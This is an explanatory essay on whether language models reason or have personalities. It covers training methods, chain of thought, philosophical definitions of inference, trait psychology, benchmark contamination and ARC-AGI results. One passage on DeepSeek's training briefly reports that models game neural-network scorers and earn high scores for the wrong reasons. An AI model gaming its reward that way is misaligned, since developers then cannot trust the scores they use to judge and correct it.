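# Whether language models reason or have a personality, and how to judge the evidence

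## What is being claimed when a model is said to reason or to have a personality

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It is a neural network, which means that its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Users and researchers often say that these models reason, meaning that they work a problem out and do not merely reproduce something from their training. People also say that each model has a personality, so that one is consistently warm and another consistently blunt from one conversation to the next. Both words come from talk about people, and neither has a settled meaning when applied to a program. Testing such a claim requires knowing roughly how the models work and which of several different things the speaker means.

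### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Ordinary software then picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text, so a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds. If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same input should give the same answer. If it picks at random, weighted by the probabilities, as is common, the same input can give different answers.

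*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) gives an example in which "sat" is the most probable token after "The cat". Under greedy decoding, a model will then produce the same sentence whether it starts from "The cat" or "The cat sat". The next prediction is the same whether a person typed "sat" or the model wrote it. (Chat products add markers that show whose turn it is, but those markers are text too.) A model's own earlier words therefore become input for its later ones, and chain of thought, described below, depends on this.

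The adjustable numbers, or parameters, get their values in training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters θ to make this sum as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that actually came next. That token adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. The formula has no term for truth or logic. A model that predicts arithmetic textbooks well must get many calculations right, but the formula doesn't specify how it does so.

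Pretraining produces a model that continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions. To make it a helpful assistant, developers use two main methods of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they keep the same prediction task but use chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Much of a model's manner comes from post-training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model of that name. To build a scorer for helpfulness, the company collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had another of its models judge which answer in each pair was better. It trained the scorer for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

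Post-training accounts for a growing share of what models can do, according to a heise online news story about the *AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert report.

### Chain of thought, from a prompt to a trained habit

Chain of thought is the practice of having a model write intermediate text before its answer. It began as a way of wording the prompt, the text a user feeds in. The usual method at the time was to show a model a few solved questions and then a new one, and Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one of their solved questions, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer is given as 11 without any working. The new question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6, and the model answered 27. When they added the working to the solved example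 (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote out its working too and reached the correct answer, 9.

Adding eight worked examples to the prompt, without changing any parameters, more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Models below roughly 100 billion parameters did not improve, and tended to write fluent steps that made no sense.

Wei and colleagues also tried to find out why chain of thought improved the scores. To test whether the extra tokens helped only by allowing more computation, they had the model write a row of dots, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed. To test whether the steps helped only by bringing up relevant knowledge, they had the model write them after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as no chain of thought. At least with those models, the gain seems to have depended on writing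 real steps before the answer. They nonetheless leave open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'".

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then fed everything back with a second phrase to prompt the final answer. The accuracy of a version of GPT-3 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples still did better (93.0% and 48.7%). On a test of everyday common sense, adding the phrase lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

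A reasoning trace is the text a model writes on its way to an answer, whether or not that text reflects the computation behind the answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering without being asked. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described it at the time as a specialized extension of the "think step by step" trick. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 1.8 problems on average and o1 solved 11.1, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). o1's score kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on the trace.

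OpenAI's announcement gave little detail about the training. DeepSeek published its own method four months later. The company first trained a model called R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, in a loop that is simple to describe. The model gets a question with a checkable answer and writes 16 attempts. A rule-based program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ for a correct final answer and for putting the trace and the answer in the right places. Each attempt then gets a score relative to its group:

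$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and the only reward counted is the one for correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program does not grade the intermediate steps. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, within limits that keep any single update small. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the question has no effect.

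Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew much longer and came to include passages that read like checking and starting over. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples written in a more conversational style, a reward for staying in one language, and further rounds of training. It used the scorers for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods, explains that the company wanted the reasoning skills to be solid before it introduced a scorer that was itself a neural network. Models can game such scorers more easily, and DeepSeek-AI found that training against them for longer led to high scores for the wrong reasons.

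Users of commercial reasoning models seldom see the trace. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that OpenAI decided with o1 to show a model-written summary instead, citing competitive advantage among other reasons, and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since adopted the same policy.

### Scaffolds and system prompts

People often use "the model" to mean a model plus its scaffold, the ordinary software that prompts it, gives it tools, stores its notes or checks its output. Some scaffolds are elaborate, such as the one in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which relies on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. But even a very simple scaffold can change a model's score. o1's score of 11.1 AIME problems, or 74%, came from one attempt at each problem. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer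 among 64 attempts, and to 93% when a separate scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, a version of o1 earned 213 points with a strategy for choosing which of its programs to submit. OpenAI estimated that it would have earned 156 by choosing at random. Anyone who quotes such a score as the model's ability should say which scaffold and how many attempts produced it.

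A system prompt is text that a company or developer places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. It may set a tone, assign a role or rule out certain topics. DeepSeek used a similar text even in training, placing a short paragraph before every question to introduce a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant first thinks about the problem and then answers. The model continues whatever text it receives, so such a description shapes everything that follows. The resulting character, whether by default or on instruction, is the model's persona. Two products can run on the same model and present quite different personas, so a phrase like "this model's personality" is ambiguous.

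### Questionnaires, reliability and validity

Psychologists mostly measure personality with self-report questionnaires, in which a person marks how much they agree with statements such as "I keep my promises" or "I enjoy large parties", often on a scale from 1 to 5. The most widely used framework, the Big Five, describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, how readily someone becomes anxious or upset). A person's answers to the statements about each trait add up to a score for that trait. A trait in this sense is a disposition that holds across wordings, occasions and situations and helps predict behaviour. These questionnaires are very easy to paste into a chat window, and researchers have done so with many models.

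Whether the resulting numbers mean anything depends on the test's reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent its results are, across its items or on repetition. Validity is how well it measures what people say it measures. If you step on a bathroom scale three times in a minute and it reads 68, 74 and 61 kilograms, the scale is unreliable and no single reading is much use. If it reads 74 every time and you weigh 70, it is perfectly reliable but wrong. If the scale is accurate but its owner takes the reading as a measure of physical fitness, the interpretation is wrong, and a better scale would not fix that. People could misinterpret a language model's consistent answers in the same way, because psychologists designed and checked these questionnaires on people.

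### Performance, process and disposition

Claims that a model reasons or has a personality come in three kinds, which need different evidence. A performance claim is about results, such as the rate at which the model solves certain problems. A process claim is about how the model gets its results, for instance by working through steps that follow from one another rather than recalling a similar solved problem. A disposition claim is about lasting, characteristic behaviour, such as a tendency to be cautious whoever is asking and whatever the subject. "It reasons" can be either a performance claim or a process claim, and people switch between the two without noticing. "It has a personality" is a disposition claim, though some who make it also mean that the behaviour has an inner source.

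A good result does not show what process produced it. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it relied on searching through vast numbers of positions, which is not how Kasparov played. Wei and colleagues read the steps a 2022 language model wrote in 50 cases where it answered a word problem correctly. The steps were wrong and the answer right by coincidence in only two cases, but someone looking only at the answers could not have identified those two.

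A model can also reason mostly well and still get the answer wrong. The same researchers read 50 traces that had ended in a wrong answer and found that 46% were almost correct, apart from a calculation slip or one missing step. Someone who graded the working would think much better of that model than someone who graded only the answers. Grading the working still leaves open whether the written steps produced the answer.

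Partway through R1-Zero's training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in its traces, in passages where the model appeared to stop and reconsider. Counting that word over thousands of traces would give decent evidence of a disposition, in this case a stable habit of writing that way. It would not establish that the model reconsidered anything, or that its answers after a "wait" were more often right. A model's habits can also improve while its results get worse. When DeepSeek rewarded the later model for keeping its traces in one language, the traces became easier to read but performance fell slightly.

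For a long time, people could argue about whether models reason by looking at performance alone, because models always failed some fairly simple problem. By late 2026 that is much harder. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it a day after its release. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) titled his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, an ironic use of a 2021 phrase for models as mere mimics. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of such systems, accepted the result in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but objected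 that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that the AI could not have done it alone. So people still argue about how much of the performance belongs to the model, and they disagree far more widely about the process. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", while Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who does not deny that the models work, compares their traces to the mumbling of someone trying to jog their memory.

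## Deciding what would count as reasoning or as a personality

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers misled themselves by giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". According to Quanta Magazine, he advised them to call such a part "G0034" instead and see whether the argument that it understood still convinced anyone. The same complaint can be made about the terms "reasoning model" and "personality". A definition of reasoning or personality is useful only if some observation could show that a model doesn't meet it.

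### Four definitions of reasoning

The philosopher Paul Boghossian gives the example of someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. A language model completes this argument easily. Whether it has reasoned depends on which of four definitions of reasoning we use.

By the least demanding standard, a system reasons if it correctly solves problems that need several steps. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers commonly judge reasoning by what a model does, such as keeping a chain of inference coherent or revising a conclusion when new evidence arrives. *Language and Thought* (2025) defends this practice, arguing that models like GPT-4 draw sensible conclusions about a wide range of described situations, and that once memorisation is ruled out, it takes little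 further argument to call this inference. Repeated failure on new problems would count against the claim that a model reasons, as would the discovery of contamination, meaning that the test questions or close copies of them were in the training data.

Many philosophers think correct answers can't be enough to show that a machine is intelligent. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) retells Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment about a machine, now usually called Blockhead, whose programmers have stored a good reply to anything a judge might ask. It would pass every conversational test by looking up its replies, but the consensus is that it would not be intelligent.

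A stricter definition requires a system to apply a procedure reliably whatever the content. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that this is what people should want from an AI system "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". The definition is close to what *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) calls formal reasoning, the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules, as opposed to informal reasoning from intuition. A system that meets it should handle the rain argument just as well with made-up words in place of "rained" and "wet", so a marked drop in accuracy would count against the system. Since people's accuracy can drop too, anyone using this definition should say beforehand how large a drop matters.

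Other philosophers look for internal states that do the work of premises and intermediate conclusions. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* holds that inference needs only the right kind of causal dependence between a thinker's representations of the premises and of the conclusion. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum ask for more: the step must follow a rule built into the system, and must happen because of the structure of the representations. They allow that a system may have such a rule and often slip in using it, so a few wrong answers would prove little. A better test is to find the state that seems to stand for "it rained", alter it, and see what happens to the answer about the streets. If the answer stays the same, that state was not serving as a premise. (Another one might have been, so a single failed search is weak evidence.)

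The most demanding definition of reasoning requires responding to reasons as reasons. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, points out that one thought can cause another without inference. A habitually depressed person may think "I am having so much fun" and then immediately think that the world is full of suffering, because the first thought caused the second. For Boghossian, a thinker infers only when they draw a conclusion because the premises seem to them to support it. He limits the discussion to conscious, voluntary reasoning, so anyone who applies his whole account to models must first settle whether models are conscious.

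*Against Coercion* (2026) sets a lower bar for responding to reasons, which an agent can meet without always acting on the best ones. It argues that current models arguably meet this bar, because they could not handle demanding conversations without tracking what users want. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) disagrees, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment and keeping track of everyone else's. People can assess models' sentences in this way, but in the paper's view the models do not keep track of commitments themselves.

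A fair test would give a model good and bad arguments for changing its answer, matched for length and insistence. If the model changed its answer equally often for both, it would be responding to pressure rather than to the quality of the arguments. The test can't settle whether a model reasons in Brandom's sense if holding a commitment is a social standing that a model couldn't gain through any behaviour.

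Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, use a different test and conclude that if models think at all, they probably only associate one idea with another. Retraining can change an association, but argument can't. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk will still feel queasy when they smell it, even after learning that the cause was poison. The three philosophers then consider the ways of changing a model's behaviour. Further pretraining resembles the fading of an association when two things stop occurring together. Fine-tuning on human ratings resembles attaching a penalty to a response. Adjusting how randomly the software picks tokens doesn't act on any particular step of thought.

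The remaining case is conversation, where a model can look very much like it is responding to a reason. For example, it can stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas after a user tells it that Baltimore is not in Texas. Gottlieb and colleagues answer that a model's parameters do not change during a chat. They argue that any beliefs a model has must lie in its parameters, so the user's statement cannot become one of its beliefs and therefore cannot be its own reason.

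This is the weakest step in the argument. They count both passing judgements and standing beliefs as thoughts, but a passing judgement needs no change in long-term storage. A person who could form no new lasting memories could still follow an argument from one sentence to the next. Their answer also rules out any conversation with a model as evidence of inference, however well the model handles the reasons it is given. They do grant that a model picking up a new rule from examples in its prompt doesn't look much like association.

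### Whether a statistical description rules out reasoning

Højer argues that language models do not reason, because of the kind of mathematical object they are. In a Markov process, what happens next depends only on the present state. A language model reads at most a fixed number of tokens, L, so if the state is the last L tokens, the model is a Markov process. Its kernel, written $\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, is the rule that gives a probability for every possible next token in each state $x$. According to Højer, training fits this rule to regularities in text, neither the network's design nor the training objective enforces logic, and where the output is logical, the data contained logical text. Højer would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample.

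The description is true but too broad. A computer running a theorem prover is also a Markov process, since its next state depends only on its current memory, yet it follows rules of logic. Calling a model a kernel also doesn't explain how it arrives at its probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about $10^{4699}$ possible full windows. No table could hold them all, so the network must compute the probabilities, and the dispute is about how it does so.

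Millière and Buckner call this kind of argument the redescription fallacy. A piano produces harmony even though it is a set of hammers hitting strings, and people think even though brain activity is neurons firing. A critic who concludes that a model cannot reason because it only predicts tokens needs evidence that a system of that kind cannot carry out the process in question. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, similarly accepts that engineers build models by training them to predict tokens, but argues that reducing them to this underrates them. The label applies equally to a model's best and worst answers, so it can't explain the difference between them. None of this shows that models do reason, since a system like Blockhead could produce the right words in a way that nobody would call reasoning.

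Højer also proposes two measurements, which are more useful than the general argument. Let $t$ be a change to the input that leaves its logic alone, such as a change of names. The model's predictions should then hardly move:

$$V\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon_T$$

Here $V$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a model gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and "8" a probability of 0.1, and after a change of names it gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The distance is 0.2, and a system that ignored names would score 0. The other measurement takes premises $x$ and a conclusion $y$ that follows from them by a rule $r$, and asks how close the model comes to certainty:

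$$\kappa_\theta(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta_r$$

Testers need to apply this criterion carefully, because a model that wrote "So the streets must be wet" where they expected "The streets are wet" would score badly even though its logic was sound.

Both measurements quantify the reliable-procedure definition, and a model could fail them. But Højer adds that they would show only that the kernel is stable. Good scores could then never count as evidence of reasoning, even though bad scores would count against it, and the denial that models reason would rest on the Markov description after all. Højer also describes training as fitting a body of text, which is incomplete for reasoning models because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble anything in the text.

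In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) focus on abduction, which is inference from an effect to a possible cause, such as from a wet lawn to rain. Weak abduction produces plausible explanations, and strong abduction picks the best of them. They imagine asking a model why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery and thickened oil, then settles on the battery, much as a mechanic might. They argue that this process only looks abductive and is at its core stochastic, meaning governed by probabilities. The training text contains many explanations written by people, often ending with the most likely cause, and the model reproduces this pattern without checking it against the world.

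Arriving at an explanation is separate from checking it. A model without tools can't test the battery as a mechanic can, but it could still have reasoned to its explanation, just as a detective who never leaves the armchair may have reasoned to a false theory.

Floridi and colleagues are less convincing when they discuss success. If a model beats people at a reasoning task, they reply that it may have learned the pattern from many similar examples. If it fails on a reworded problem, they take this as a sign that it never understood. If results are interpreted this way, none could favour the other side. They do make one testable prediction, that people will adapt to a puzzle with an unfamiliar twist where a model may fail. They also write that a language model "proves nothing". This is now hard to maintain, because Quanta Magazine reports that an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem,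 a well-known open problem in mathematics, in May 2026.

### Retrieval or a method

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) proposes that language models do "universal approximate retrieval" rather than principled reasoning. On this hypothesis, a model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from a vast and inexact memory of text, whereas a database returns exactly what was stored in it. The model's output is always a mixture, so it can be inventive but also wrong. To reason in a principled way, the model would have to be able to establish from first principles that a guess is correct. Kambhampati compares the difficulty of telling retrieval from reasoning to the job-interview question of why manhole covers are round. Interviewers may once have learned from it how a candidate thinks, but now they mostly learn who has studied lists of interview questions.

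To separate the two, Kambhampati's group used Blocks World, a standard exercise in planning how to stack blocks into a required arrangement. GPT-4 produced correct plans about 30% of the time. The researchers then disguised the names of the actions and objects, which left the problems logically unchanged. GPT-4's performance collapsed, while conventional planning programs were unaffected. One would expect GPT-4's performance to drop this way if it had been relying on familiar words.

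Newer models do much better on the same kind of test. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new planning tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with a program. They gave each task once with ordinary names and once with random strings instead.

| System | Tasks solved with ordinary names | Tasks solved with random strings |
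|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces show that it regularly recognised the disguised problems in four of the eight domains. For instance, it identified a puzzle about pushing things around a grid as the computer game Sokoban. It may then have drawn on similar problems from its training. But it solved seven fewer tasks than before both across those four domains and across the four it never recognised, so recognition doesn't seem to explain why it held up so well.

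If GPT-4's collapse was evidence for retrieval, Gemini's result is evidence against it, at least where retrieval means reliance on familiar words. A defender could say that the newer models retrieve something more abstract, such as the outline of a strategy. Gemini did often use a well-known strategy in Blocks World, putting every block on the table and building from there. But people who have learned a method also recall it and apply it to new cases, so this version of the hypothesis is much closer to the view that models reason. By 2026 Kambhampati was telling Quanta Magazine that models are somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, nearer to pattern matching, and that most of the time they probably don't learn the underlying algorithm. The retrieval hypothesis is testable only if it specifies how far a problem must be from the training data before retrieval should fail.

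When Quanta Magazine asked whether a tool such as Lean had helped produce the unit distance proof, Bubeck replied that the model reasons as a human would. He said that people don't use Lean when they reason, and that anyone could read the chain of thought. If he meant only that the model worked without an outside checker, inspecting the scaffold could confirm or refute the claim.

The claim needs much more evidence if it is about process. OpenAI had published only a rewritten summary of the trace, and even a raw trace may not reflect what produced the answer, as experiments with meaningless traces suggest. "Like a human" also calls for a comparison with people, for example of which problems take longest and which mistakes are common. Bubeck offered none and said that it was more productive to talk about what the models can do, which again means judging them by correct answers. Melanie Mitchell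 of the Santa Fe Institute argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI works through non-human mechanisms. She could be right even if models follow procedures reliably, just as Deep Blue won at chess without playing the way Kasparov did.

### A trait as a summary or as a cause

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses "personality" to mean only patterns in a model's questionnaire answers, and states that a pattern which stays consistent across generation settings does not imply any enduring characteristic. Most people who call a model warm or cautious mean more than that, and they may mean either of two things.

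People who call a model cautious may be summarising its past behaviour, such as adding a warning to 80 of its last 100 answers about medicine. Used this way, the word can't explain the warnings, because it only describes them. Or they may mean that something in the model causes the warnings and would cause similar behaviour elsewhere, say in answers about money. This is a much bolder claim, and a record of warnings about medicine does not establish it.

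Psychologists have argued over the same difference in people. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) disputed how well traits predict behaviour, and *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* credits this critique with setting off the person–situation debate. One side holds that people act similarly enough over time to be worth describing by general traits, and the other that behaviour depends mostly on circumstances. *‘…What God and the Angels Know of us?’* describes a classic study of honesty in 8,000 schoolchildren, in which the children who inflated their test scores were not reliably the ones who cheated at a puzzle. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, though critics question how sound such experiments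 are. The paper also notes that many tests of models' moral values assume those values are stable.

Part of the answer was to average over many occasions. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at $r$ (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), the expected correlation between two averages of $k$ occasions each is

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.2$, behavior on one occasion is a poor predictor of behavior on the next, but averages over 20 occasions correlate at about 0.83. Someone's average honesty can therefore be quite stable even though nobody could safely predict what that person will do tomorrow. *How Stable, Really?* reports the same combination in research on people, with moderate consistency over long periods and a lot of short-term variation.

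Later theories included this variation in the idea of a trait. One treats a trait as the spread of a person's behaviour over many occasions, so an extravert acts outgoing more often than other people but still has quiet days. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that each person's behaviour varies in a stable pattern. Someone may be talkative with friends and silent at work, year after year, and averaging their behaviour would hide this characteristic pattern.

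Under each of these views, a model would need a different kind of stability. If a trait is a summary of behaviour, the average over a stated range of conversations must be similar in a fresh sample, though single replies may differ widely. If a trait is a distribution of behaviour, the proportions of cautious and incautious replies must recur as well. On Mischel and Shoda's view, the same variation must recur in the same situations, so a model that is always blunt about code and gentle about illness would qualify. If a trait is a cause of behaviour, it need not appear in every situation, since a cautious character may be invisible when nothing is at risk. But it must produce the predicted behaviour in situations that were not used to identify it, and changing the supposed cause must change that behaviour.

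A researcher can easily put the same question to a model a thousand times, but this tests only one situation, and under greedy decoding the answers should be identical whatever the model is like. A trait is also a way of comparing individuals, so calling a model "warm" means little until someone has given other models the same conversations. Repeated runs of one model can't provide that comparison, because they all come from the same individual. The system prompt is hard to classify because it could count as part of the situation or as part of the person, depending on whether the trait belongs to the network or to a character it presents.

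### Matching claims to tests

| What the speaker means | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches correct answers to problems that need several steps | New problems with checkable answers | It keeps failing, or succeeds only where the answers were in its training data |
| It applies a procedure reliably whatever the content | The same problems with new names, numbers or wording | Accuracy drops by more than a limit set in advance |
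| It has internal states that serve as premises and intermediate conclusions | Alter a state that seems to stand for a premise | The answer stays the same, or changes in a way unrelated to the premise |
| It responds to reasons as reasons | Good and bad arguments of equal length and insistence | It gives way to both equally often |
| It only retrieves approximately | Problems at a stated distance from the training data | Accuracy holds up beyond the distance at which retrieval should fail |
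| It reasons as a human would | Compare its errors and the problems it finds hard with people's | The two differ widely |
| Its questionnaire answers form a pattern | Repeat the questionnaire under other generation settings | The pattern disappears |
| A trait word sums up its usual behaviour | Two separate samples from the same range of conversations, with other models for comparison | The averages disagree, or other models score the same |
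| Its behaviour varies with the situation in a characteristic way | Repeat the same set of situations | The ups and downs do not recur |
| A trait causes its behaviour | Change the supposed cause and observe many situations, including new ones | Behaviour does not shift as predicted |

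## Testing on problems the model cannot have seen

A correct answer is poor evidence of reasoning if that answer was in the model's training data. This problem, called contamination, is usually accidental. Researchers publish a test, other people copy its questions onto websites, and developers later collect those websites for training. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) argues that training collections are now so large that they almost certainly contain at least one question from a published test.

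One leaked question hardly matters, but a large share of them does. If a model has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the questions and can solve a share $a$ of the rest, its score is

$$s = c + (1 - c)\,a$$

With $c = 0.2$ and $a = 0.5$, the model scores 60% although it can solve only half of the problems it hasn't seen. An uncontaminated model that solves 60% of the problems would get the same score.

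The most direct way to check whether a model has seen a test is to search its training data for long runs of words from the test. Usually only the developer can do this, because companies rarely publish their data, and the search misses translations and paraphrases. Outsiders have to rely on the model's behaviour. They can type in the first half of a question and see whether the model completes it word for word. If it does, it has almost certainly seen the question, but a model that can't recite a question may still have learned the answer. Outsiders can also compare scores on questions published before and after the date when the training data ends. A sharp drop at that date suggests that the model saw the earlier questions, unless the later ones are harder. They can also alter known questions and see whether the score falls.

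None of these checks can prove that a test is clean. Many testers therefore try to use questions that the model can't have met.

### Private, fresh and generated questions

The simplest remedy is to keep the questions secret so they can't spread across the web. But testers normally have to send the questions to a company's servers to test its model, so secrecy then depends on what the company does with them. Outsiders also can't check secret questions for mistakes. And a developer who knows what kind of question is on the test can still train a model on thousands of similar ones.

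Freshly written questions, such as those from this year's mathematics olympiads, rule out copying by any model whose training data ends before the contest. They work for this purpose only until the next round of training. Srivastava and colleagues think contamination is likely even with new olympiad questions, and point out that the supply runs out. Contest problems also tend to reuse ideas from earlier contests, so a new question may require only a known method.

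A program can write questions without limit. Srivastava and colleagues built generators for 44 kinds of task, from sorting lists to Sudoku, and used conventional solving software to find every correct answer to each puzzle. Their case against contamination is a short calculation. If a task has more than $10^{15}$ possible versions and the training data holds fewer than $10^{12}$ of them, the chance that a randomly generated puzzle is already in the data is below

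$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{15}} = 10^{-3}$$

The guarantee depends on the number of versions. For two kinds of puzzle, the paper elsewhere gives that number only as more than $10^{12}$, which is too low to support the guarantee. One is the N-Queens puzzle, in which the solver places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The generator uses boards from 4 to 12 squares wide and may add starting constraints. Without those constraints there are only nine different puzzles, and solutions to all nine are easy to find online. For most of the other tasks, an exact copy is very unlikely.

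A model that hasn't seen a problem may still remember how to solve problems like it. The standard method for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, is in countless textbooks, and it still works after the generator renames the pegs. Srivastava and colleagues count learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning, and say this is what they want to measure. That is reasonable if reasoning means applying a procedure reliably, but it doesn't show whether a model could have found the procedure itself. On the hardest tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, averaged 56.21%. GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.81% when it had no tools, so some of its apparent skill had come from software.

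### The ARC-AGI tests

The best-known attempt to design tests that a model can't pass from memory is ARC-AGI, a series that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and the nonprofit ARC Prize now runs. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red, or to slide every object down until it hits something. The model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

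Each task has its own rule, so knowing the answer to one doesn't give the answer to another. The tasks need only basic ideas, such as what counts as an object or which of two things is larger, so knowledge of history or chemistry doesn't help. According to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports leading scores only on a "semi-private" set of tasks and a fully private one, to reduce contamination and overfitting (tuning a system too closely to one test). It has appointed a panel of academics to audit how it verifies scores, though AI companies sponsor its work.

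People find the tasks fairly easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version. For the second, ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize gave each task to between two and ten members of the public, at least two of whom solved it. So people can solve every task without training, but an average person would not necessarily solve them all.

When Chollet and colleagues described ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In early December 2025, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's results table.

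Leaked answers can't easily explain that rise, since the tasks were hidden and many companies' models improved. Practice on similar grids is a better alternative explanation. ARC Prize publishes example tasks, and anyone can write a program that makes more. A model trained on enough of them might become very good at coloured grids but at little else.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, gives some evidence on this point because its format is so different. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all of the games. Frontier models scored under 1% at launch. In July GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, and as late as November a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. Those models'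 skill with ARC-AGI-2's grids evidently didn't carry over to the games. But in September GPT-6 Astra almost completed ARC-AGI-3 as well, which weakens the conclusion, easy to draw in July, that high scores on ARC-AGI-2 reflected practice.

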